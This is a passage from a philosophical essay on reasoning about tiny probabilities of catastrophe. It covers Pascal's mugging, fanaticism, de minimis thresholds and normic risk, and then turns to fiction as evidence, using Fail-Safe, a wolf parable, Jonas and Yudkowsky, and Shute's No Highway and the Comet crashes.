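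A person who always multiplies probability by stakes, and who puts no upper limit on value, is committed to fanaticism, the view that a large enough stake can outweigh any probability, however tiny. People who count only those now alive have some protection from this conclusion. With eight billion lives at stake, a catastrophe with a probability of 10^-20 has an expected loss of less than a billionth of a death. Even with Broome's tens of trillions of future lives, the expected loss would be negligible. But anyone who counts future people must also give some small credence to there being vastly more of them than Broome's conservative estimate, and that can make the expected loss large again.

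### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Rejecting fanaticism also creates problems. Beckstead and Thomas (2020) illustrate them in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* with a story about a dying woman. God gives her a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives her 10 years with probability 0.999, then to swap that for one that gives her 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by a tenth of a percent.

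| Swaps accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | about 0.998 |
| 693 | 10^693 | about one in two |
| 13,808 | 10^13,808 | about one in a million |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than one in 10^21 |

Every swap looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 of them she has traded a certain year of life for almost certain death. If she approves of the whole series, she is what Beckstead and Thomas call reckless, which amounts to being a fanatic about years of life. If she refuses a swap because she thinks no prize, however large, could make up for the slight drop in probability, she is timid. Her only other option is a non-transitive ranking, in which each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. If she also thinks the first ticket is better than the last, every ticket is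 worse than some other, and she has no best choice.

The small-chance argument is about harms, and a similar series of prospects leads from one certain death to a tiny chance of an enormous number of deaths. Someone who denies that the last prospect is worse than the first, but keeps a transitive ranking, has to be timid about harm. The most natural way to be timid is to say that there is a limit to how bad suffering can be.

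Beckstead and Thomas find this especially hard to accept. Suppose a year of suffering for 10^10 people is already close to the limit, and there are two gambles on a coin flip. In the first, 10^10 people suffer for a year on heads, and one person has an enjoyable day on tails. In the second, 10^80 people suffer for a year on heads, and the one person has two enjoyable days on tails. The second gamble comes out better because the extra suffering hardly counts.

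They also have an argument against timidity in which no step makes any outcome much worse. A machine has a 10% chance of being switched on, and if it is, it saves 1,000 lives. An engineer redesigns it to save 10,000, but with a 1% failure rate, and when it fails it saves 999. That is clearly an improvement. The next design has the same failure rate and is better again, saving 100,000 lives, or 998 when it fails. The thousandth redesign saves 10^1003 lives, or none when it fails. The chance of saving anyone has dropped from 10% to 9.9%, but the last design is still better than the original because each step was an obvious improvement. A timid person has to deny that one of the redesigns is an improvement.

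Timidity can also make a choice depend on remote events that it cannot affect. If there is a limit to how much good there can be, the value of saving a million people depends on how close the universe already is to it. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* objects that we might then need to know what happened in ancient Egypt to rank two options. It concludes that fanaticism is highly plausible compared with the alternatives, and his *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends the Egyptian argument against later critics.

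Few people would find his conclusion easy to live by. In *Summary*, a short account of Wilkinson's paper, Harris describes a donor with £1,500 who can either buy mosquito nets, which would very probably save a life, or support a project to simulate brains on computers, which might let valuable life continue indefinitely but is probably physically impossible. If the project's expected value is high enough, a fanatic funds it and lets the malaria victim die. Recklessness also brings back the problem with Schell's infinite stake, since Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless person must prefer even the tiniest chance of an infinite reward to any certain finite reward.

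None of these options is comfortable, but someone can object to a 1% chance of killing everyone without choosing between them. Even if the woman in the story had no idea where to stop, she would still have good reason to accept the first few swaps.

### Thresholds and the splitting problem

The obvious way to stop the series is to set a de minimis threshold, a probability below which a risk may be ignored in deciding. The name comes from a legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Smith observes that people ignore small risks all the time. If he is cooking and finds he is missing an ingredient, he may consider whether the shops are open, but probably not whether he will kill someone on the short drive there.

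Decision theorists can add a threshold to an ordinary expected value calculation. They remove every outcome whose probability is below the threshold, scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add to 1, and then calculate as usual. Any threshold above one in a billion excludes the stranger's nuclear strike.

It isn't clear where to set the threshold. Some risk managers propose a single number for all purposes, which looks arbitrary. Others base it on the risks people already run in daily life, but these risks vary from place to place and people do not always ignore them. A threshold also doesn't rule out every long shot. If it is set at one in 100,000 and value has no limit, a person must still give up any sure benefit for a 1.1-in-100,000 chance of a large enough prize.

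The main trouble is that a risk can be split into parts that each fall below the threshold. Suppose 1,000 steel anchors hold a dam in place. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of snapping this year, independently of the others, and if any of them snaps the dam will burst and drown 10,000 people. The threshold is one in 100,000. An inspector who assesses the anchors one by one will ignore them all, because each risk is a tenth of the threshold. But the chance that at least one anchor snaps is 1 − 0.999999^1,000, or about one in 1,000. That is a hundred times the threshold, with an expected loss of about 10 deaths. Whether the inspector may ignore the danger therefore depends on whether he assesses each anchor separately or the dam as a whole.

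The parts need not be separate pieces of equipment. In Smith's example, one house in 10,000 has asbestos in its walls. Half of these houses have blue asbestos and half have brown, and the two kinds are equally harmful. If the threshold is one in 15,000, a man who wants to drill a hole to hang a painting has to consider the chance of releasing asbestos, but he may ignore the chance of releasing blue asbestos and the chance of releasing brown, because each is only one in 20,000.

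Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, tests two rules for describing outcomes, and neither solves this problem. An agent is deciding whether to give a friend with a headache a pill from a pile of 10 million that look identical. Ten are poisoned and the rest are painkillers. Suppose the agent ignores any outcome with a probability below one in five million. The first rule groups outcomes that are equally bad. If the poisoned pills are equally deadly, together they pose a one-in-a-million risk, which the agent has to consider. But if the first would kill one person, the second two people and so on, each is a separate outcome that falls below the threshold, so making the pills deadlier makes it acceptable to hand one over. The second rule describes outcomes as finely as possible. Every pill, including the harmless ones, is then a separate outcome with a probability of one in 10 million,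 so the agent ignores them all and has nothing left to calculate.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which they call tail discounting. It ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and discounts only those at the extremes, where the probability of getting something at least that bad, or at least that good, is below the threshold. Because this adds up the probabilities of all the worst outcomes, the inspector can no longer get the danger discounted by listing the anchors separately. The drawback is an abrupt change at the threshold. A year of suffering for 10^80 people, with a probability just below the threshold, counts as no worse than an hour of suffering for one person with a probability just above it.

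Adding up the probabilities within each decision doesn't help when the risk is spread across many decisions. Lewis estimates that crossing a British road without looking carries roughly an 8-in-a-million chance of serious injury. A pedestrian who ignores chances below one in 100,000 could cross this way every day, but over 70 years would have about an 18% chance of at least one serious injury.

Such cases have led some philosophers to reject thresholds. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020) argue that a theory of how people ought to decide should not include a de minimis rule, because either it tells people to ignore things they should not ignore, such as the sure death of a person, or people with ordinary limits on their time and information cannot use it. Applying the rule to each risk separately allows a large risk to be split into parts small enough to ignore, while applying it to all risks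 together requires someone to know them all. Terje Aven and Seif replied that the principle is still useful for handling risk in practice. *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren 2022) examines their defence. The two positions are similar if a threshold is only a way of saving effort. For example, an inspector may reasonably decide not to investigate a single faint scratch on an anchor, as long as someone has checked the combined effect of all the scratches.

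### Risk as abnormality

Smith thinks that ignoring some risks is more than a way to save effort, and that thresholds fail because they measure the wrong thing. He proposes to decide which risks people may ignore by how *abnormal* the outcome would be, meaning how much it would call for a special explanation. A 20-minute bus ride that takes an hour needs one, such as a breakdown or a diversion, but a poker opponent's better hand doesn't, even if such hands are rare. Smith calls risk measured this way normic risk. The more explanation an outcome would need, the lower its normic risk.

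The two measures can give very different results. In one imagined lottery, a ticket is drawn from a huge barrel, and an innocent person is put to death if it is the one marked ticket. With enough tickets, the lottery is less likely to cause a death than a drive to the pharmacy. Yet most people would drive there to get a friend painkillers but would refuse to run the lottery for the same purpose. Normic risk fits this reaction. A death on the drive would need explaining, perhaps by failed brakes or a driver who lost consciousness, but drawing the marked ticket would not, since one ticket had to be drawn and it could just as easily have been that one as any other.

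Normic risk also behaves differently when someone divides an outcome into narrower ones. Smith gives each outcome a degree of abnormality, ab, which is 0 for a perfectly normal outcome and rises with the explanation required. Explaining the easier of X and Y is enough to explain why "X or Y" happened, so ab(X or Y) is the smaller of ab(X) and ab(Y). If releasing some kind of asbestos is normal enough to count, then releasing at least one of blue and brown must be too. Every pill in the pile is as normal a choice as any other, so the agent may never ignore the poisoned ones. After excluding outcomes that are too abnormal, Smith uses ordinary probabilities to weigh the rest.

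The rule that protects against splitting causes a different problem, which Smith raises himself. After an earthquake, builders hold up a damaged roof with 20 supports, and the roof will fall if any one of them gives way. Each support has passed careful tests, so its failure would need a special explanation. By the rule for "or", the roof's fall is no more normal than the failure of the most fragile support, so prospective residents may ignore it. But if each support has a 5% chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that the roof falls is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Likewise, if every anchor in the dam has passed inspection, then under normic risk the inspector may ignore the possibility that the whole dam bursts, as well as the possibility that any given anchor snaps.

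Smith could make the threshold stricter when lives are at stake, but he admits that this would look ad hoc without an independent reason. He also stresses that people are entitled to ignore an abnormal outcome but never obliged to. In his 2025 paper, he still calls it "troubling" that a risk with a high probability could be ignorable, and he leaves the problem unsolved.

Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson raise a related objection that normic risk would let people ignore some of the worst dangers simply because they are strange. For example, very high levels of radon, a radioactive gas, would be abnormal in a building. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. A high level in a particular building would need an explanation if, say, a test had come back clean, but not if people knew only that radon levels are low on average. He also denies that people must always consider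 the most extreme outcomes, since the shopper may surely forget about the envoy.

The reply works for radon but leaves a serious difficulty for complex technology, where disasters usually happen only after several safeguards fail. Investigators expect to find a special explanation after almost any airliner crash or reactor accident. Normic risk could therefore excuse designers from considering the outcomes they most need to prevent. It better explains why Shue requires a known mechanism before a danger counts, since a disaster that passed his test would need little further explanation if it happened.

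### The chance of disaster and the chance of preventing it

Lewis works on reducing the risk of human extinction. Some people he meets put the chance of a particular danger at only one in 1,000 or one in 10,000, and say that working on it would therefore be falling for Pascal's Wager. He answers that people routinely guard against dangers as unlikely as one in a million and consider this ordinary prudence.

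Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, by his estimate, and he could find no fatal crash caused by one since the 1990s. Even so, airlines fly aircraft that can land after losing an engine, and pilots rehearse engine failure in simulators and plan for it before each take-off. Perhaps one building in a million collapses each year, yet people don't ridicule inspectors for being thorough. Astronomers search for asteroids even though he puts the chance of a "planet killer" between one in a million and one in 10 million per century.

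Lewis concedes that some of these precautions may cost more than they are worth. He says that would make them unreasonable, but that nobody could have dismissed them in advance just because the probabilities are small. He makes no claim about a probability of 10^-60. His examples are persuasive for chances of one in a million that engineers can estimate from long records. They are less persuasive for a catastrophe that has never happened, because someone who guesses one in a million may be unable to say why the chance isn't one in a billion.

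The usual reply to the charge that worrying about AI is Pascal's mugging is that estimates of the chance of catastrophe, such as Hubinger's, are around 10%, which is far too high to be Pascalian. This is correct as an answer to people who think the danger itself is too improbable to discuss.

It doesn't address a different version of the charge. In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, published in April 2026, Thornley imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to fix the toss in return for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but that is no reason to pay, because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin. An offer is Pascalian if it has only a tiny probability of *making a difference*, however likely the disaster is. Someone who defends a career in AI safety therefore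 has to show that one person's work has a reasonable chance of preventing the catastrophe. Thornley thinks it does, because the outcome is still open and most people are only a few acquaintances away from the politicians and executives who will influence it.

How much the distinction matters depends on who is deciding. In an invented example, the risk of extinction is 10%. A treaty between governments that halved the risk would have a one-in-20 chance of preventing extinction, which is worth 400 million expected lives. If one company withdrew and its rivals carried on, the risk might fall only to 9.99%, a difference of one in 10,000. A single researcher who resigned might lower it by one in a billion. That is still worth eight expected lives, but with an effect this small, the researcher also has to ask whether resigning could make matters worse by a similar amount. Readers who replied to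 Thornley's post pointed out that people who cite a high p(doom) are often arguing about what a government or society should do, and it is fairly safe to assume that a government could make a substantial difference.

The small-chance argument is simplest when one person creates the danger alone, because the two probabilities are then the same. A man who plays Russian roulette with a stranger's head can remove the whole one-in-six chance by putting down the gun. As came up in the dispute over premise 3, a company in a race can answer that its own share of the danger is smaller than the total, and a large baseline risk does not refute that answer.

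The company should not take too much comfort from it. Another reply to Thornley is that the worry about mugging disappears when many small actions add up to a large change. If 10,000 people together lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, each person lowers it by one in a million on average. Anyone who dismisses each contribution as too small must also dismiss the whole percentage point, and so repeats the dam inspector's mistake with people in place of anchors.

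## What a fictional story can prove about risk

The mugger, the dying woman and the dam inspector are fictional, but this doesn't weaken the arguments about them, because the teller sets the probabilities. Novels and parables about disaster are harder to assess because readers may also treat them as evidence of how likely the catastrophe is, and some authors encourage this.

### *Fail-Safe* and the laws of probability

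In *Fail-Safe* (1962), a best-selling novel by the political scientists Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, American bombers attack Moscow by accident. Radar picks up an unidentified object near Greenland, and the bombers speed to their "fail-safe" points, where they will either turn back or go on to attack the Soviet Union. The object turns out to be an off-course airliner. Most of the bombers go home, but an electronic fault sends six of them on towards Moscow, and nobody can recall them. To convince the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the attack is a mistake, the President promises to bomb New York in return, and both cities are destroyed.

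Time quoted the preface, in which Burdick and Wheeler called their story "true". They wrote that experts largely agree an accidental war is possible, and that it becomes more probable as the defence system grows more complex. They added that the accident might not happen the way they described, but that "the laws of probability assure us that ultimately it will occur."

They were right if the yearly chance of an accidental war is above zero and stays the same until one happens. If that chance is p, the chance of at least one accidental war in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n, as with Parfit's reactor components. This approaches 1 as n grows.

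Martin Hellman, a professor at Stanford University, estimates the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at around 1% a year, with a range of roughly 0.3% to 3%. His figure covers more than accidents, but it shows how quickly a constant yearly chance adds up.

| Yearly chance | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 14% | 45% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 3% | 26% | 78% | 99.8% |

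The word "ultimately" doesn't specify how long the wait might be. At 1% a year, the chance of a war reaches one half after 69 years. Hellman also considers a one-in-100-million chance per year that deterrence fails, and at that rate reaching one half would take 69 million years. The sentence in the preface would be true in both cases, but people now alive would have much reason to worry only in the first. People deciding whether to keep bombers on alert for another decade need to know the chance of a war in that decade.

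The inference can also fail if p falls. Suppose p is 1% in the first year and halves every year because governments keep improving their safeguards. The yearly chances then add up to 2%, so the chance that a war ever happens is just under 2%. A slower fall might not be enough. If p is 1% in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the yearly chances add up without limit and a war is certain in the end. Even then, the chance of one within a million years is only about 13%.

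Burdick and Wheeler expected p to rise. A 1962 essay in New Left Review also predicted that the probability of an accidental war would multiply along with the number and power of the weapons, but it conceded that nobody could quantify the chances of human error, mechanical failure or political misunderstanding. If p does rise, war is certain in the long run. But whether it rises depends on engineering and institutions. The laws of probability can't show that p will rise, or even that it is above zero. Someone who is 50% confident that the safeguards make an accidental war impossible should be at most 50% confident that one will happen, however long the period.

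The decades since 1962 do little to settle the matter. Even if the chance of accidental war had been a constant 1% a year, there would have been a 53% chance of avoiding one in the 64 years after the novel appeared.

### A fantasy or a claim of fact

Time's article was an attack on the novel, and it listed several errors about how the Strategic Air Command, which operated the bombers, really worked:

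- Bombers that went as far as their fail-safe points would fly singly to separate points, not in squadrons.
- The headquarters in Omaha had no machine like the one whose fault starts the attack.
- No bomber carried the "black box" that displays the order to attack in the novel.
- A bomber at its fail-safe point had to turn back unless its pilot received a positive spoken order to go on. If communications failed, the bombers would go home.

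The first error doesn't affect the chance of a war, but the last one affects it a great deal. In the novel, a broken part sends bombers to Moscow, whereas in the real system a broken part would tend to bring them back. Time called the novel's version a complete reversal of the fail-safe principle.

Even so, the list doesn't show that an accidental war was impossible, since a false warning could still have led somebody to give a genuine order. New Left Review's essay opened with a newspaper report of such a warning. In November 1961 a key electronic system failed, and for four minutes the Strategic Air Command thought the United States might be under attack. Crews rushed aircraft loaded with hydrogen bombs onto runways around the world. The commander suspected a signal failure and did not alert the President. Neither the novel nor Time's list shows how often a person in his position would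 fail to catch such a mistake.

*How Safe is Fail-Safe?*, a review in a New Zealand newspaper in July 1963, found the story alarming and well told but hardly credible, because so many attempts to recall the bombers fail one after another. "The dice are loaded," the reviewer wrote, and the events "do not seem to follow the laws of probability at all."

Suppose an attack can go ahead only if five independent safeguards all fail, and each has a one-in-10 chance of failing. The chance of all five failing is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. A novelist can simply write that they all fail. But the preface was about accidental war of *any* kind, and there may be many routes to one besides the one in the plot. The chance that at least one of them leads to war could be far higher than the chance of the plot's sequence. The reviewer's complaint is therefore a reason to doubt the plot, but not the preface.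 For the same reason, a more credible plot would have done little to support the preface.

In *Nuclear Holocausts*, a study of atomic war in fiction, Brians accepts that any particular accidental war is extremely unlikely and that critics can answer the technical points in *Fail-Safe*. He thinks such novels work mainly as metaphors, and that the mere possibility of an accidental war horrifies readers. This explains well why *Fail-Safe* frightened people, but it gives up the claim that the war will happen.

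Critics disagreed over whether anyone should check a novel for accuracy. Sidney Hook, a philosopher at New York University, expanded his review of the novel *Fail-Safe* into a short book, *The Fail-Safe Fallacy*. Time quoted him calling the novel "intellectually scandalous" and "morally objectionable". He thought it exaggerated the risks of defending freedom so much that readers would lose sight of a greater and more immediate danger to the free world. Robert Brustein, reviewing the film *Dr. Strangelove* in 1964, called Hook's book an "embarrassing performance" because it used detailed technical argument to refute a shoddy fantasy.

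The quarrel continued in The New York Review of Books, where Kenneth Stern, a colleague of Hook's, said Hook's book was never meant as literary criticism. Hook had wanted to stop a best-seller from spreading the false idea that a bomber might start a war because the air force lacked a precaution that it already took. Brustein replied that Hook was welcome to correct mistaken ideas about deterrence, though he was not fully convinced by Hook's confidence in the military's controls. But he said the novel was too trivial to deserve any criticism, and that anyone who criticized it could not tell imagination from reality.

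Hook (1964) answered that Brustein had missed the point, because the book "claimed to be not fantasy but sober 'truth.'" He added that many shoddy works have done harm, and that his own review had exposed the claim that accidental war was inescapable.

Hook was right about this. Once Burdick and Wheeler had told readers that the laws of probability guaranteed an accident, anyone was entitled to ask whether that was true. Brustein's defence would work for *Dr. Strangelove*, or for *Fail-Safe* without its preface. Hook could show that Burdick and Wheeler had not proved war inevitable, but it might still have been likely enough to be unacceptable. His own claim that freedom faced a much greater danger also compared two risks, so it needed evidence about both.

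Taking many stories together would not give a better estimate, because counting novels about each cause of war would measure what writers enjoy writing about. Brians finds that a very large number of fictional nuclear wars start by accident, and suggests that the idea appeals to writers with a taste for the absurd. Factual discussions of accidental war often mention a submarine commander whom headquarters can't control, yet Brians knows of only one novel on that theme, a farce.

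*Fail-Safe* is more useful as a test of principle. The question is whether a president may kill millions of people in New York, without their consent, to prevent a war that would kill many more. Brians considers this bargain the least persuasive part of the book, and notes that Herbert Gold had already suggested in a satirical story that nobody could limit a nuclear war once it began. If a reader objects that the exchange would not really stop the war, the storyteller can stipulate that it would, and the moral question remains. The same is true of later nuclear dramas, such as the film *A House of Dynamite*.

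### The boy who cried "5%"

An online parable adapts the fable of the boy who cried wolf to small probabilities. The boy shouts that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers run out, find nothing and call him an alarmist. The next day he hears rustling and shouts the same thing. Only some of them come, and again there is no wolf. On the third day nobody comes, and a wolf eats them all. The moral is that people should expect many false alarms before an unlikely catastrophe, and should not take them as strong evidence that it won't happen.

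The moral is sound. If the boy's 5% estimate is exactly right, 95% of his alarms will be false, so the villagers are wrong to think that one quiet day shows he was wrong.

The story's ending, however, is unlikely. If each alarm carries an independent 5% chance of a wolf, the chance that one comes within three alarms is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. In roughly six villages out of seven, the villagers would have ignored the third alarm without harm. It would take 14 alarms for a wolf to become more likely than not.

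The exact sequence in the parable, two false alarms and then a wolf, has a probability of 0.95² × 0.05, or about 4.5%. Someone else could write a parable in which the same boy, with the same accurate 5% estimate, raises 60 alarms and no wolf ever comes. That outcome is very slightly more likely, with a probability of 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. Readers would conclude from the first parable that people should heed small probabilities, but they might conclude from the second that boys exaggerate. Both lessons depend on an unlikely outcome that the writer chose.

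The villagers don't know that the true rate is 5%. Suppose they consider 5% and 0.1% equally likely. Each false alarm is slightly more likely if the rate is 0.1%, so they can compare how well the two rates predict what has happened.

| What the villagers have seen | Probability if the rate is 5% | Probability if the rate is 0.1% | Which rate it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 false alarms | 0.95² = 0.90 | 0.999² = 0.998 | 0.1%, by 1.1 to 1 |
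| 60 false alarms | 0.95^60 = 0.046 | 0.999^60 = 0.94 | 0.1%, by about 20 to 1 |
| 60 false alarms, then a wolf | 0.046 × 0.05 = 0.0023 | 0.94 × 0.001 = 0.00094 | 5%, by about 2.4 to 1 |

After two false alarms, their credence in the lower rate should rise only from 50% to about 52%, and after 60 it should be about 95%. The parable is right about two alarms, but it would be wrong to tell people that false alarms never count. People who warn of disaster many times, each time giving it a sizeable probability, do lose credibility if none ever happens.

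A single wolf would outweigh all 60 false alarms, because a wolf is 50 times more likely at the higher rate. But if the wolf eats everyone, nobody is left to learn from it. People only ever see a record without a catastrophe of that kind, so they have to look for other evidence. The villagers could ask the boy how he reached his figure and, if he goes by tracks and missing sheep, count the sheep themselves.

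Quiet days are also weaker evidence if the villagers' response can prevent an attack. A crowd running out with torches might frighten away a wolf before anyone sees it, and the villagers would then record a false alarm even though the boy had saved their lives.

A rate of 0.1% isn't enough to decide whether to stay in bed. If 100 people live in the village, ignoring an alarm still has an expected loss of 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 deaths, and avoiding that is surely worth a short walk in the dark. But answering every alarm may not be worthwhile if it wears the villagers out so much that they lose part of the harvest. In the parable, responding seems to be no burden, so premise 3 of the small-chance argument, that a safer course exists with a bearable burden, is true only because the author left the burden out.

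### Jonas and Yudkowsky on imagined disasters

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (German 1979, English 1984), Hans Jonas gave the fullest defence of imagining disasters. He thought people needed little help to fear nuclear war, because the danger of violent death arouses fear by itself. He was more worried about slow catastrophes from rising production, consumption and population. Most of their victims will live in the future, and nobody is attached to them yet.

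In *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, Dinneen (2014) writes that Jonas described two duties. People must first use reason and imagination to form an idea of the distant effects of their actions. They must then train themselves to be moved by that idea. Jonas contrasted this deliberately cultivated fear with the kind Thomas Hobbes wrote about, which overcomes people whether they want it or not.

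Jonas also wanted to use imagined cases to discover principles, whereas in ordinary casuistry lawyers and moralists test an already accepted principle on a difficult case. Someone who pictures a future in which biotechnology has changed people beyond recognition, and recoils from it, may notice for the first time that something about being human matters to them. Jonas thought it was enough for this purpose to know that such a future was possible. A principle found this way would be no less certain if the forecast turned out to be wrong, because he meant the imagined cases to serve "not as proofs but as illustrations."

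This is a reasonable account of how a story can support premise 2, that the catastrophe would be too bad for ordinary benefits to offset, or premise 4, that nobody may take such a chance. But even with these premises, people may recoil from something merely because it is unfamiliar, so they need to examine the reaction before they turn it into a principle.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against using fiction as evidence in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, an essay that MinibearRex (2011) dates to 16 October 2007. He found that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, people immediately mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He believed that these stories distorted the discussion even though hardly anyone thought they were true.

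Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's remark that films never show humanity suddenly going extinct without warning. Bostrom says this may be much more probable than human heroes defeating an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. Yudkowsky argues that correcting for such biases would not be enough, because stories don't contain probability distributions. To show this, he wrote a few lines of a story that does. Its hero boards an alien spacecraft carrying a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. The result is unreadable. A novelist has to choose one weapon, even where a forecaster could say "I don't know".

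He also argues that a story leads people to start with the wrong question. Asking whether AI will put people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, picks out one very detailed future among an enormous number. He treats that future as needing about 100 bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds in its favour. Without evidence, its chance would be around one in 2^100, or one in 10^30. Nearly all of the evidence is needed just to justify considering that future, and someone who begins by debating *The Matrix* has skipped that step.

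Yudkowsky noticed that people who make this mistake treat a film more like a historical precedent than a prophecy. They ask "didn't that lead to nuclear war?" as though the events had happened on some other planet, but nobody who had watched *The Terminator* hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of its nuclear war. He once made the same mistake. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as a sign that connecting brains to computers would not make people much more intelligent, Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware. Then he realized that the character had never existed. The only evidence was Vinge's decision to write the character that way, which might or might not reflect what Vinge expected.

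Jonas could accept most of this, since he never claimed that an imagined disaster shows how likely a real one is. Yudkowsky's warning is about premise 1, the chance of catastrophe, while Jonas's method for discovering values concerns premises 2 and 4. Yudkowsky's own Pascal's mugging is also a made-up story, but he doesn't commit the fallacy there, because he stipulates a tiny probability and asks what follows.

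Jonas and Yudkowsky disagree about how to begin thinking about a new danger. Jonas wanted people to picture frightening futures and be moved by them. Yudkowsky thought people would rely on a vivid picture instead of reasoning, and would overlook possibilities that no one had dramatized. Experiments would have to measure how far stories shift people's estimates, but his worry applies whatever the size of the effect, because any shift that comes from a film rather than from evidence makes an estimate worse on average.

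As a partial safeguard, Jonas wanted the imagined futures to come from the best available science, but he admitted that the scientific forecasts of his day were too uncertain to rely on. This uncertainty does little harm while people are only looking for principles. It becomes a serious problem when they follow his further rule and give priority to the gloomy forecast over the hopeful one in deciding what to do. The rule doesn't specify which of many gloomy forecasts to act on, so they may well guard against the one described most memorably. To choose between them, people need some idea of how likely each is, or at least Shue's test of whether there is a known mechanism and the conditions for it are building up.

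Jonas's forecasts are also hard to check afterwards. As Franzini Tibaldeo explains, Jonas held that people make a prophecy of doom "to avert its coming". If the disaster never happens, the prophet may have been wrong, or people may have listened and prevented it. The villagers with torches have the same difficulty. Settling either case requires finding out whether the danger was real, which for the villagers means finding out whether there was a wolf.

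### *No Highway* and the Comet

A disaster in a story sometimes seems to come true. In Nevil Shute's novel *No Highway* (1948), Theodore Honey, a scientist at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough, studies metal fatigue, in which repeated loads break a part that could easily bear any one of them. He calculates that the tailplane of a new airliner, the Reindeer, will break after about 1,400 hours in the air. One Reindeer has already crashed, and hardly anyone believes his explanation.

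In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners to carry passengers, broke up over the Mediterranean. Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* reports that the British government's lawyer opened the public inquiry by citing *No Highway* and said that metal fatigue had destroyed the Comets too. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on Shute says the Comets crashed "for exactly that reason".

The Comet's failure differed considerably from the one in the novel. Investigators at Farnborough put a Comet in a tank, repeatedly filled its cabin with water under pressure, and flexed its wings with jacks to imitate rough air. After the equivalent of 9,000 hours of flight, the skin of the cabin split near a window. They then found a similar break in wreckage from the first crash. The Nevil Shute Norway Foundation's *Metal fatigue and the real Mr.Honey* explains that small cracks had started around a hole close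 to the windows and spread until the skin tore open.

| | The Reindeer in *No Highway* | The Comet |
|---|---|---|
| Part that broke | Tailplane | Cabin skin near a window |
| Explanation | Changes inside atoms | Cracks growing where stress was concentrated |
| Hours flown | About 1,400, by Honey's forecast | 3,681 for the first aircraft lost in 1954 |

The atomic theory was Shute's invention. The Foundation suggests that he chose it because atoms were new and exciting after the war and a committee could plausibly argue about such a theory. Honey's precise forecast is also unrealistic. At a meeting in 1949, a Farnborough scientist pointed out that samples of a component with an average life of 10,000 hours could fail thousands of hours earlier or later.

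Shute was right that fatigue could bring down an airliner, and he drew on existing research. In a 1959 magazine interview listed in Centre for Scientific Archives' *Pugsley Alfred Grenvile* (2024), he named Alfred Pugsley's work on metal fatigue as the inspiration for the novel. From 1941 to 1945, Pugsley ran the department at Farnborough that dealt with aircraft structures (Harper and Powell, *Pugsley, Alfred Grenvile*, 2023), and engineers there were carrying out fatigue tests when Shute wrote the book. Readers who already knew about that research would have learned nothing more about the danger from the novel. Other readers might have learned that an experienced aircraft engineer took fatigue seriously, which is some evidence, but much weaker than the tests themselves.

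There is no sign that Shute foresaw a fault in the Comet specifically. Airminded's *The medium and the engineer* points out that he had left aircraft manufacturing years earlier and that the prototype had not yet flown. If he had known something, he could have warned the manufacturer, de Havilland, instead of writing a novel. The University of Houston's series on engineering gives him more credit, suggesting that his sound engineering instincts led him to a story that matched later events.

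A later accident supports a forecast only to the extent that the forecast gave it a higher probability than people otherwise would have. In 1948 it was fairly safe to claim that fatigue would one day destroy an airliner. The claim that a Reindeer's tailplane would break at 1,400 hours was much bolder, and nothing like it happened. Readers remember *No Highway* as prophetic because the Comets crashed. Brians discusses dozens of novels about nuclear wars that never took place, and if such a war had happened, somebody would probably have praised the closest match for its foresight. To judge whether novelists are good at predicting disasters, people would have to count the failed predictions too.

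The story helped people understand the accidents once the investigation was under way. Learning on Screen has preserved a Farnborough briefing on the Comet that assumes most of the audience will have seen the film of *No Highway* and know why fatigue matters. But the evidence that might have prevented the crashes came from a laboratory.

The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Civil Aircraft Accident* (1955), the official inquiry report, describes a test de Havilland ran in 1953, before either crash. Engineers raised and lowered the pressure in the front section of a Comet's cabin about 18,000 times, until the skin cracked from fatigue at the corner of a window. No Comet in service had then made more than about 800 pressurized flights, so the company took the result as proof that the cabin was safe by an ample margin. A reader of *No Highway* might have asked sooner how much fatigue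 life varied from one cabin to the next, but answering that would have required testing more cabins.

Shute's plot is more valuable as a test of premise 4. Halfway across the Atlantic, Honey realizes that he is on a Reindeer that has flown for about 1,400 hours, and that some 200 people may die if his theory is right. After the plane lands safely in Newfoundland, he raises the undercarriage on the ground, wrecking the aircraft so that it can't take off again. His theory is still unproven. If it deserved a credence of only 5%, letting the aircraft fly on would have had an expected loss of 0.05 × 200 = 10 lives, whereas stopping it damaged one repairable airliner and caused a great deal of embarrassment. The decision would have been just as good if the tailplane had been sound for another 10,000 hours, though it is easier to approve of because Shute later proves Honey right.

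## What a real disaster can prove about risk

The Comet crashes proved that metal fatigue could destroy a jet airliner, but not that anyone had been reckless. Losses can come from bad luck as well as bad judgement. Showing that bad judgement caused a particular loss requires evidence of what people could have known beforehand and what else they could have done.

### Clifford's shipowner

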